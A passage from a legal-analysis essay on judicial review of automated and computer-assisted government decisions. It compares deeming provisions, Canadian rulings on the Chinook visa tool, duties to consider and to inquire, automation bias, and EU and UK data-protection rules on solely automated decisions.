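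Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 that would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decision-making and give people a right to a fast review. For high-risk decisions, it would also require human oversight and a power to override the computer. This goes beyond saying whose decision it is, because somebody would have both the power and the duty to look at the computer's work. Chaney reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but she consulted people in her own electorate, so this is weak evidence of national opinion. Private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

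### Answers from four other countries

In Britain, the question arose over tax legislation that allowed "an officer" to impose certain penalties. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tribunal cancelled penalties for a late company tax return because a computer had issued them and no officer had made the determination. In *Rogers and Shaw* (2019), a higher tribunal was more lenient, holding that a notice to file a tax return did not have to identify the officer who gave it.

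Parliament then passed section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets the tax authority itself do anything that an officer can do under tax legislation, with or without a computer. The section also applies to the past, except where a taxpayer had already won on this point before 11 March 2020. The Australian guidance would have the law name a responsible official, but section 103 does not. Such a law can also favour the agency. The company in *Khan Properties* had no difficulty getting a hearing and won because no human had made the decision, but section 103 took that argument away from later taxpayers.

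Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. If the law leaves the authority any latitude, the whole decision stays with a human. In Australia, by contrast, an agency can turn part of a discretion into fixed rules and then automate those rules.

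Spain is closer to the Australian model. Article 41 of its 2015 law on the public sector covers acts that an authority carries out wholly by electronic means, with no direct involvement by a public employee. The authority must establish beforehand which body is responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system. It must also name the body that answers for the act, so anyone who challenges it knows where to go, and the people who designed the rules have their own duty.

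Since 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed automated decisions where nothing requires case-by-case consideration, or where an official has already considered whatever does. Automation is also generally allowed only if the individual can ask the authority to correct the decision, free of charge, before going to court. If an official takes that request seriously, the person gets human attention after the decision instead of before it. This suits a system with many simple cases because officials spend their time on the people who object, but it is less useful to people who do not realise that anything is wrong.

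### A defendant without deliberation

The charge against attribution is accurate as a description. If the NDIS agency automates most of its claims, its CEO will officially make hundreds of thousands of decisions a day and know about almost none of them. A refusal letter in the CEO's name could mislead people into thinking somebody had considered their case. The NDIS Act reduces that risk by requiring most such letters to disclose the computer's role.

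But a threshold rule only has to determine whether a court can hear a complaint, and a deeming provision does this easily and with more certainty than either judgment in *Pintarich*. It also protects the recipient of an automated grant, because the agency cannot claim that nobody made a decision. Making officials think about cases requires a different kind of rule, such as Germany's exclusion of discretion or the override that Chaney proposes. Parliament can pass both, and the case for attribution is weak only if Parliament passes the deeming provision and does nothing more.

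How much this matters depends on which question is automated. For Ms Hale's income, someone could think carefully about the definition once, write a correct rule and check that the software follows it. An officer who repeated the arithmetic for each claimant would add little. The question of whether she provides constant care is different, because nobody can assess her father's needs in advance. A deeming provision that covered that question would give her access to a court, but not the human judgement she seems entitled to under the Act.

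At levels 1 to 3 Ms Hale does not need a deeming provision, because an officer decided her claim. At level 5 the provision gives her a reviewable decision, whichever test the court prefers. Level 4 is harder, because the provision attributes to the CEO what the program does, but not what the officer does when she approves 200 refusals in ten minutes. The Parliament of Australia memorandum treats a program that recommends an outcome as mere assistance, which generally needs no express authority, and describes a human's final decision as a check on the computer. As a result, a refusal that no human saw would have a clearer legal status than one an officer approved in three seconds.

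## Whether an official's signature is enough

Deeming provisions do not settle the case of an officer who approves a program's recommendation. One view is that the officer's signature is enough. She made the decision, so a court can review it, and the software she used does not matter. Canada's Federal Court has come close to this position in a series of visa cases. Critics agree that the court can review a signed refusal, but argue that the signature may hide an unlawful process, which the court should be willing to examine.

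### The Canadian visa cases

The cases concern Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed in 2018 to handle a growing number of visa applications. It arranges an applicant's details in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. According to IRCC's briefing note *LANG* (2022), a sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made processing 18% to 30% more efficient, and the program does not use artificial intelligence or recommend outcomes. It is therefore closer to the machine summary at level 2 than to the recommendation at level 3, although the ready-made reasons supply some of the text that an officer would otherwise write.

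IRCC chose Abigail Ocran's case to test whether the official record in a Chinook case was complete. Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, wanted to study business administration in Calgary at her uncle's expense, and an officer refused her a study permit. In the Federal Court's *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Little dismissed her claim because the evidence allowed the officer to reach that conclusion. Christian (2022) wrote in *Canada Study Permit Litigation* that IRCC had hoped the court would approve Chinook, but that the court did not do so. IRCC acknowledged that the court had not ruled on whether the record was complete. It still took the judgment as a sign that using Chinook does not lead to indefensible decisions, though one upheld refusal is weak evidence for that.

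The Federal Court went further a year later in *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, who had been refused a work permit, argued that Chinook had used artificial intelligence to generate the decision, and that the decision could not be reasonable until someone explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but considered its use "irrelevant" because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. Brown said the court had to decide whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable, and that doing more would "elevate process over substance".

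This is the clearest statement in the Canadian cases that a signature is enough, but the facts make it a weak precedent for rubber-stamping. The Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted Haghshenas's description of it. The officer's notes also contained specific doubts about the engineer's salary, a projected first-year profit of more than $540,000, and the lack of any estimate for warehouse space, which suggests that someone had read the business plan.

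Later applicants did better when they challenged the reasons instead of the software. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes three cases from 2023. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes consisted largely of stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond said that stock phrases were not automatically improper, but that the court had to be satisfied that the officer had thought about the facts. He set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly answered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. Grammond did not find that Chinook had caused this, but the case suggests that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the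 officer only part of the application.

The fullest discussion is in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and she wanted a Canadian management degree to help her run another. The officer refused her application, doubting that the degree was a "logical progression". Justice Battista set the refusal aside because her study plan had explained the progression in detail and the officer had not said why the explanation was inadequate.

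But Battista rejected all of Mehrara's arguments about Chinook. He thought her estimate of how much time the officer could have spent on her application rested on untested assumptions. He also refused to drop the usual presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. He held that the department did not have to produce the officer's working notes, because an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to an assessment of the reasons. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, Mr Pintarich lost because of what Mr Celantano had been thinking.

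Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, concludes that the court still upholds assisted processing where an officer remains responsible for the final decision. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* adds that a challenge based on speculation about an officer's use of artificial intelligence will not succeed, and that a 2025 case, *Pjetracaj*, may point towards a requirement of "clear evidence".

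### The case for looking only at the reasons

Officials have always relied on other people's work. A junior officer may collect the documents, summarise them and draft the letter, but the senior officer who signs it still makes the decision. If courts do not normally investigate how the junior officer prepared the draft, it is not obvious why they should investigate a program that does the same job.

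Reviewing the reasons also spares applicants having to prove how the software worked. Mehrara won using only her own evidence and the officer's explanation. If she had needed to show that Chinook caused the error, she would probably have lost, because every day the department deleted the material that Chinook generated.

A court can also correct an error without knowing where it came from. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports on *Horvath*, a Federal Court ruling from November 2026. A tribunal had taken away a man's refugee status, relying partly on a quotation from an earlier judgment that did not exist. The quotation answered the pivotal question of whether harassment was a serious crime. Justice Grant found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about and sent the case back. Nobody had raised artificial intelligence in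 the proceedings, the man's lawyer did not believe it was involved, and the tribunal directs its members not to use it. Grant could have dealt with the quotation in the same way if a chatbot had invented it.

Battista also thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read every note an officer made before reaching a conclusion. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the case, his approach is consistent with deliberative secrecy, the general rule that courts do not look into a decision-maker's internal deliberations without some reason to suspect unlawfulness. The commentary concludes that people who want to know how government uses technology should try access-to-information requests and law reform instead.

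These arguments are good when the officer's reasons reveal the fault, but less convincing when the reasons are brief, as *Ocran* and *Mehrara* show. Both officers doubted that the applicant's study plan made sense. Justice Little accepted that Ocran's officer had not really explained why, but found no reviewable error, partly because the law does not require visa officers to give extensive reasons. Mehrara had submitted such detailed evidence that the officer's failure to answer it was obvious. An applicant who submits less evidence may receive equally poor consideration and be unable to show it.

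Software that writes the reasons for a decision creates a further difficulty. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefits. The program would analyse the hearing transcript and the documents and recommend an outcome. A human referee would review the draft and sign it if they agreed. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Critics feared that a referee might approve a mistaken finding of fact, which a court would have no power to replace with its own.

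A well-written draft would discuss the evidence whether or not the referee had read any of it. So as programs get better at writing reasons, those reasons become weaker evidence that an official thought about the case. Human drafters already created this problem, but a department could never afford to give every officer a skilled drafter for every claim.

Some files contain "risk indicators", which warn officers about trends the department has detected, and an algorithm that searches past applications can help to identify them. Mehrara's file had none, but Battista left open a different result in a case where they were present, because the record might then be incomplete. He also said that deleting Chinook's material every day "may not reflect best practice". The Canadian cases therefore give only limited support for ignoring a tool that recommends an outcome, as the one at levels 3 and 4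 does.

### Failure to consider the case

The legal scholar Oliver Butler uses the term "augmented decision-making systems" for systems in which artificial intelligence assists an official without replacing them. Typically, a program recommends an outcome or makes an initial classification, and a person reviews it and acts on it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, adopts Butler's term and notes that the public authority remains legally responsible for the decision. The authority must therefore comply with the ordinary grounds of review.

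The most natural complaint about a quick approval is that the officer did not consider the case. Pasquale traces the Australian duty of active consideration to *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over a proposed development on land that a group of First Nations women regarded as sacred. Legislation required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett said a minister could have help finding out what the material contained, but could not rely on "an assessment of their worth made by others". Justice Kiefel said a minister who read only a summary would be considering someone else's view of the representations.

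Under Burchett's distinction, a program that finds the relevant pages or accurately reports their contents helps an officer learn the facts, but one that recommends refusal has assessed how much weight they deserve. At level 3 the officer opens Ms Hale's file and makes her own assessment, so she satisfies Burchett's test. At level 4 she adopts the program's assessment without making her own.

*Tickner* also weakens the argument from staff work, because the minister had relied on people and the court still held that he had not done what the legislation required. Pasquale argues that a language model is a worse assistant than a law clerk because it only predicts words and has no experience of the world. This may affect the quality of the advice, but the legal argument does not depend on it. If an official must form her own view, she fails to do so by adopting the view of a program or even of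 a very capable colleague.

The duty has limits, however. The decision in *Tickner* depended on legislation that required a minister to consider particular documents, and the High Court of Australia has since been more accepting of summaries. In *McQueen* (2024), it held that a minister personally deciding whether to restore a visa could rely on a department's summary without reading the original representations. This makes it harder to challenge a decision simply because the officer read a machine summary. But the ruling can hardly protect an officer whose summary leaves out the decisive fact, as the summary of Ms Hale's bank statements left out the insurer's name.

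No rule fixes how many minutes an official must spend on a decision. In *Carrascalao* (2017) and *Chetcuti* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia inferred from the short time a minister had with the papers that he had not properly considered them. The court treated the short time only as evidence of that failure. Pasquale notes that the submissions in *Carrascalao* ran to more than 700 pages, and thinks requiring a minister to read every page would be excessive. He would require careful attention to the core arguments and to any supporting points that might decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he suggests giving the task to more people.

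This standard seems sensible for Ms Hale's claim too. An experienced officer might need only a minute to check one bank deposit, but could not decide in a minute whether 80 pages of medical letters and care diaries show constant care, unless something reliable had already identified the important passages.

An applicant under the ADJR Act can take this argument too far. If Ms Hale proves that the officer reached no conclusion about her claim, the department could rely on *Pintarich*. It would be safer for her to argue that the officer decided to refuse her claim without considering the evidence of care.

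### Fettering and delegation

An official fetters her discretion by following a rule so rigidly that she never considers whether to make an exception. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an officer who unreflectively follows a program's prompts could do the same. According to Pasquale, this argument can be made in Britain and Australia but not in the United States, where the courts focus on whether an agency has adequately explained its action.

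Officials may lawfully have policies and usually follow them, provided they remain willing to make exceptions. By analogy, an officer may usually follow a program's recommendations. A very high rate of agreement would not prove that she had fettered her discretion, because the program might usually be right. An instruction never to override the program would be much better evidence that she had, as would a screen that offered no way to override it or a target that left her no time to disagree.

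The argument also applies only where the official has a discretion to fetter, so it suits the question of constant care better than the mistake about income. The ADJR Act lists a related fault, exercising a personal discretion at the direction or behest of another person. Those words fit a supervisor's order better than a program's output, unless the program applies a supervisor's instructions.

Unauthorised delegation is a more radical complaint. An official who is given a power by Parliament generally needs statutory authority to pass it to someone else. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, suggests that Canada and Britain legislated for some automated decisions because of concern that using a computer would break this rule. An officer's signature seems to remove the problem, because the person with the power has used it. To succeed, Ms Hale would have to show that the approval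 was a formality and that the program had exercised the power.

That would be difficult even at level 4. The officer could have opened the file and rejected the recommendation, and Brown's reasoning in *Haghshenas* would lead a court to say that the officer, not the software, made the decision. The argument would be stronger if the agency had not let her disagree, as with the Australian aged care assessors who at first had to accept their tool's result. But a finding that the program was exercising the power would cast doubt on every refusal issued in the same way. A judge is likely to prefer a narrower ground if one is available, such as a finding that the officer ignored the file, which would affect only that case.

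### The duty to make reasonable inquiries

The House of Lords set out the duty to inquire in a dispute about schools, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). A local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing pupils for them before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

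Huq explains that Lord Diplock asked two questions about the order: whether the minister had asked himself the right question, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties were so great that it was unreasonable for the council to proceed. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection process without them. Diplock concluded that the minister had not adequately informed himself.

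Later cases set a demanding standard for claimants. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the court said it is mainly for the public authority to decide what inquiries to make. The claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not just that another inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

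Huq argues that an authority that relies substantially on artificial intelligence may have to inquire into the system as well as the individual case. If the system's recommendation strongly influences the outcome, information about whether the system is suitable and reliable may be central to a rational decision. How much the authority must find out would depend on the legislation and on how heavily officials rely on the system. Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq discusses, doubts that the usual standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where artificial intelligence threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the usual standard is adequate because what an authority needs to know already varies with the circumstances.

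Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt because it does not require a new standard of review. It is also useful in practice because a busy department could choose to put its effort into checking the cases or checking the program, as long as it did not neglect both. An officer who checks each file thoroughly depends less on the program, so her department may need to know less about how reliable it is. But if officers approve recommendations without opening the files, the decisions depend almost entirely on the program, and the department should have good evidence that it works.

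It would be unrealistic to expect the officer to test the software herself. Even at level 3, she probably does not know how the program classifies bank deposits. The department can find out, and Huq's argument makes most sense if the duty falls on the whole department. But a department that had tested the program on a reasonable sample of claims would probably meet the *Tameside* standard, even if the test had missed the problem with insurance payouts.

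A Canadian case, *Barre* (2022), comes close to what Huq has in mind. As Daly describes it, a tribunal took away two people's refugee status after the government produced photographs that seemed to match them to Kenyan students. The two refugees objected that the match probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women and other women of colour. Justice Go set the decision aside, mostly because the tribunal had not given adequate reasons for refusing to look into this. But the refugees had raised their suspicions before the tribunal decided, which Ms Hale could not do if the department never told her it used a program.

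Australian courts recognise a narrower duty to inquire than the one in *Tameside*. It generally covers only an obvious inquiry about a critical fact that is easy to establish. Ms Hale may meet even this test. A single deposit of $9,100 is unusual for someone who earns $520 a week, it decides whether she meets the income limit, and the officer could have identified the payer by looking at the bank statement. A general inquiry into the program's reliability would be much harder to fit within the Australian rule.

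### Automation bias as a legal fault

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Kazim and Tomlinson explain how it could lead to faults that are grounds of review, though it is not a ground itself. An officer who pays attention only to a program's prompt may ignore relevant considerations, fetter her discretion or fail to find out enough about the case. She may also take an irrelevant matter into account if she uses an output for a purpose its designers did not intend. For example, the department might score claims so that those with unusual deposits are more likely to be picked for a random audit. An officer who treated a high score as evidence that Ms Hale was earning too much would be misusing it.

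Kazim and Tomlinson also draw on psychology to distinguish omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the program did not flag it, from commission errors, where someone follows the program's bad advice. The officer who trusts a summary that leaves out the insurer makes an omission error, while the officer who accepts the recommendation to refuse makes a commission error. A court is likely to view the first officer's process more favourably because she did think about the claim, but she still refused it on a false basis.

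Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that it may be unclear whether a program's output was relevant. She imagines a system that looks for 14 target shapes among 23. It picks out seven, and four of them are targets. More than half of its selections are correct, but it misses ten of the 14 targets. If the targets were claims from people with incomes over the limit, the department would overlook most of them and wrongly flag three eligible people. Williams argues that different measures of quality suit different purposes, and that there is no settled law yet on which to use when.

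In many cases a court would not need to discuss automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that if an officer overlooked something relevant, the claimant can often see this from the decision and complain about it directly. Cases are harder when the claim depends on the bias itself, for instance because every applicant whom a program marks as high risk is refused. The court would then have to decide whether officials had become too dependent on the program. The agency usually holds the evidence for that, so it is risky for most claimants to have to prove automation bias, even if it helps explain what went wrong.

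### Sixty recommendations in an hour

Suppose an officer approves 60 recommended refusals in an hour. The system's log shows that she spent 40 minutes on four difficult claims and 20 minutes on the other 56, or about 21 seconds each. The program recommended refusing Ms Hale's claim, one of the 56, because her income was over the limit and she had not shown that she provided constant care. The officer approved the refusal without opening her file.

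| Ground | What Ms Hale would need to show | What the 21 seconds would add |
|---|---|---|
| Error of law | The officer adopted a calculation that wrongly treated the insurance payout as income | Nothing, since the error would be the same after an hour's thought |
| Failure to consider | The officer ignored important evidence of care | Strong support, if that evidence was only in the file |
| Fettering | The officer would have followed the recommendation on care whatever the file contained | Some support, but an instruction not to override the program would be better |
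| Unauthorised delegation | The approval was a formality and the program really exercised the power | Little, if the officer was free to disagree |
| Failure to inquire | The officer missed an obvious and easy check on the deposit or, on Huq's argument, the department relied on a program without knowing enough about its reliability | Some support, because it shows how heavily she relied on the program |

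If income had been the only reason for the refusal, the error of law would be enough for Ms Hale to win. She would not need the log or have to show the court that a program was involved. But the second reason, the finding about care, could support the refusal by itself, so the department could argue that the mistake about income made no difference. Ms Hale would therefore have to challenge that finding too.

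Ms Hale's best argument on that point is that the officer failed to consider the evidence. The department might answer that the screen displayed a summary of it. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the officer could have read about 84 words in 21 seconds. That might be enough for a short, accurate summary of a simple claim, and *McQueen* would help the department if the summary contained everything important. The summary would not be enough if it omitted a doctor's letter stating that Ms Hale's father could not be left alone. Ms Hale would also have had a realistic prospect of a different outcome if the officer had read that letter.

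A court cannot simply condemn every approval the officer gave in that hour. She spent an average of ten minutes on each of the four difficult claims and may have considered them properly, even though she used the same program and approved them in the same session as Ms Hale's. But it would be misleading for the department to defend the other 56 approvals by citing the average of one minute per claim.

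If Ms Hale won, the court could order a different officer to decide her claim again, as Battista did in *Mehrara*. The department could not repeat the mistake about income, because the court would have ruled on what the definition means. But the program might well make the same recommendation about care, and the new officer could lawfully agree with it after reading the whole file.

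## The rule that gives special rights only where human involvement is not meaningful

Ms Hale is better placed in an Australian court if a careful officer handled her case, because an officer who reached her own conclusion has clearly made a decision. Data protection law in the European Union and Britain instead gives people extra rights, including the right to have a person intervene and the right to contest the outcome, when software makes important decisions without meaningful human involvement. These rights do not apply if an officer was meaningfully involved from the start, so human input that satisfies the mental process test can also rule them out.

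Australia has no general law of this kind, so suppose Ms Hale makes the same claim in Britain or an EU country, under the same rules on care and income.

### Article 22 and its British replacement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies use personal information. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what the GDPR means, treated this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

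An organisation may still leave such a decision to software if a contract makes that necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation authorises it and protects the person's rights. A welfare department would normally rely on legislation. The CJEU held that such legislation must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that the change is not retroactive. Under Article 22C, an organisation that leaves a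 significant decision to software must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive information such as health data. This could matter to Ms Hale because the evidence that she provides constant care includes medical letters about her father. The department could not leave the assessment of those letters entirely to software without explicit consent, unless the law required or authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest in using the data. This restriction would not apply to a program that looked only at her income.

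The EU may change its own rule, Article 22. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, included a change to the article that the campaign group EDRi thought would weaken it. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states dropped that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that three-way negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission would follow. The draft suggests what member states want, but it does not determine the final text. The existing Article 22 applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

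### What makes involvement meaningful

Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as their finances or reliability. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, proposed more detailed criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

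The reviewer must have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. The Australian aged care assessors who at first had to accept their tool's result would not meet this requirement, no matter how long they spent with the older person.

The officer must also be competent, which the ICO takes to include training in the system's logic, limitations and risks. Few benefits officers could explain how a program classifies bank deposits, so a strict reading would disqualify many careful officers. It would be more realistic to require the officer to know what the program tends to get wrong. If she knew that it sometimes mistakes insurance payouts for wages, she would have a reason to check Ms Hale's large deposit.

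The reviewer must also have access to the facts and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), appears to expect more. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the AP's July 2025 guidance requires a human assessor to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. An officer who only confirmed that the recommendation followed from the program's figures would not meet that standard.

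Finally, the review must be capable of affecting the outcome. The ICO wants the person to assess the decision at a point that ensures "actual impact". A good test of this is whether the outcome would have been different if she had reached a different view. The phrase cannot require her to disagree with the program, because then a careful officer who accepted a correct recommendation would not count.

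The ICO would apply these criteria to each decision. If a department thoroughly checked one refusal in 20, the other 19 would still be solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in a particular decision. The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. If an officer looks at Ms Hale's claim only after she complains, the officer's review is one of the safeguards and does not change how the department made the original decision.

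These criteria are not yet settled. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Article 22D also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. A submission to Parliament on the bill, *Part 5 (Data Protection): Clause 80 (Automated Decision Making)*, objected that this let a minister redefine a central concept. The objection is fair, since a regulation could treat bulk approval as meaningful and remove the safeguards from thousands of people. A minister could also use the power to protect them by specifying that bulk approval does not count.

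Parliament has already chosen a weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who has ten minutes to get through 200 cases has that opportunity in each one, even if she never uses it.

### When a score is itself the decision

The CJEU's main ruling on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to remove entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weighting secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

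The CJEU rejected the argument and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. A department could make much the same argument about a program that only recommends refusals.

The CJEU was worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had used OQ's data. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

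Under *Bond*, an Australian court would probably have treated the score as a step towards the bank's decision, even if SCHUFA and the bank had not been private companies. Ms Hale's argument that officers accept 99 of every 100 recommendations is close to the one that succeeded in *SCHUFA*, but *Tang* makes it difficult to argue in Australia.

The ruling may be hard to apply to other tools. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that it was less clear that the score was a decision than that it met the other conditions of Article 22. The CJEU resolved the point by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. In another case, someone would have to prove that officials relied on the tool to the same extent. A high rate of agreement between the officials and the tool might not be enough by itself, as with a claim that an officer fettered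 her discretion.

It is also unclear how far the ruling covers a tool that a department uses internally. The CJEU referred to a situation with three parties, in which the organisation making the final decision could not explain the score. A department that runs its own program can obtain the explanation, so this problem does not arise. The broader concern remains, however, that the department could avoid Article 22 by describing the step that really settled the claim as preparatory.

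The Dutch parliament discussed a similar problem after the AP had given advice on automated tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025), a letter from a junior justice minister, records that a member of parliament asked whether the CJEU's interpretation was stricter than the AP's.

### The right to an explanation

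In 2025 the CJEU considered what an organisation must tell someone about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked about the assessment, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced the result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in detail would be enough. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

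That kind of explanation would be very useful to Ms Hale. If the department told her that she would have met the income limit without the $9,100 deposit, she would see the mistake immediately. She could then point out that the money came from her insurer, without understanding the program.

The Dun & Bradstreet case also dealt with trade secrets, which matter when a department buys its software from a company. An organisation that considers some of the information secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

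The right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest automated decisions. The CJEU tied it to decisions covered by Article 22, so someone whose case an officer meaningfully considered may not have this right. They can still use the ordinary right of access to their personal data, which includes a profile an organisation has generated about them. Even at level 3, Ms Hale could ask for her file and find the income figure of $1,220 a week.

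British courts may take these two rulings into account but do not have to follow them, because the CJEU made them after the Brexit transition period ended.

### The Uber fine

The AP fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's regulators, published a summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it detected suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low, and permanently deactivated the account if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

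The AP found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked with the AP on the case, wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the AP had based its conclusion on a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. Uber disagrees, and a spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said that the company's policies include human reviews. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M*, Uber maintains that a human is always involved in a permanent deactivation, while the AP found that some took place without one. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

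The case is good evidence that a regulator will not simply accept a company's policy as proof of what happened. It is weaker evidence about nominal reviewers, because the AP found no human involvement at all and did not have to judge whether a brief approval was meaningful. The case also took a long time. The complaint, made on behalf of more than 170 drivers, reached the CNIL in 2020.

### Enforcing the rights

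People can use these rights against companies as well as public bodies, as the cases about SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet and Uber show, so a claimant does not have to prove that anyone exercised public power. But only individuals have these rights. The NDIS provider that challenged the rejection of 6,362 claims could not have used them because it is a company.

A person can complain to the regulator, which can investigate and impose a fine, but a fine does not compensate the person or reverse the decision. In the EU, if the regulator rejects the complaint, the person can challenge the rejection in court. OQ asked the data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse to act against SCHUFA, and when he refused, she challenged the refusal in an administrative court. SCHUFA argued that the court could check only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly, but the CJEU held that the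 court could fully review his decision.

A person can also sue the organisation directly for compensation. Ms Hale might do this if the refusal had left her unable to pay her rent, but she would have to show that a breach of data protection law caused the loss. Proving that the department misunderstood the definition of income might not be enough.

In most cases the right to contest the decision would be more useful to her. A person who intervenes under Article 22C could look at the bank statements again and tell the department to pay her. This resembles merits review, but Article 22C does not require the person to be independent or to respond within a fixed time, or the intervention to be meaningful. Under the equivalent rules for the police, a force that relies on an exemption from the safeguards must reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". Still, a court would probably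 not accept a three-second intervention under Article 22C, because it would defeat the purpose of the safeguard.

A breach of Article 22C can probably also support a claim for judicial review in Britain, because a public body that ignores a statutory duty acts unlawfully. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal upheld part of Ed Bridges's claim for judicial review of live facial recognition by South Wales Police. One reason was that the force's impact assessment did not comply with the Data Protection Act 2018. That case concerned a different duty, so it does not establish how a court would treat a breach of Article 22C.

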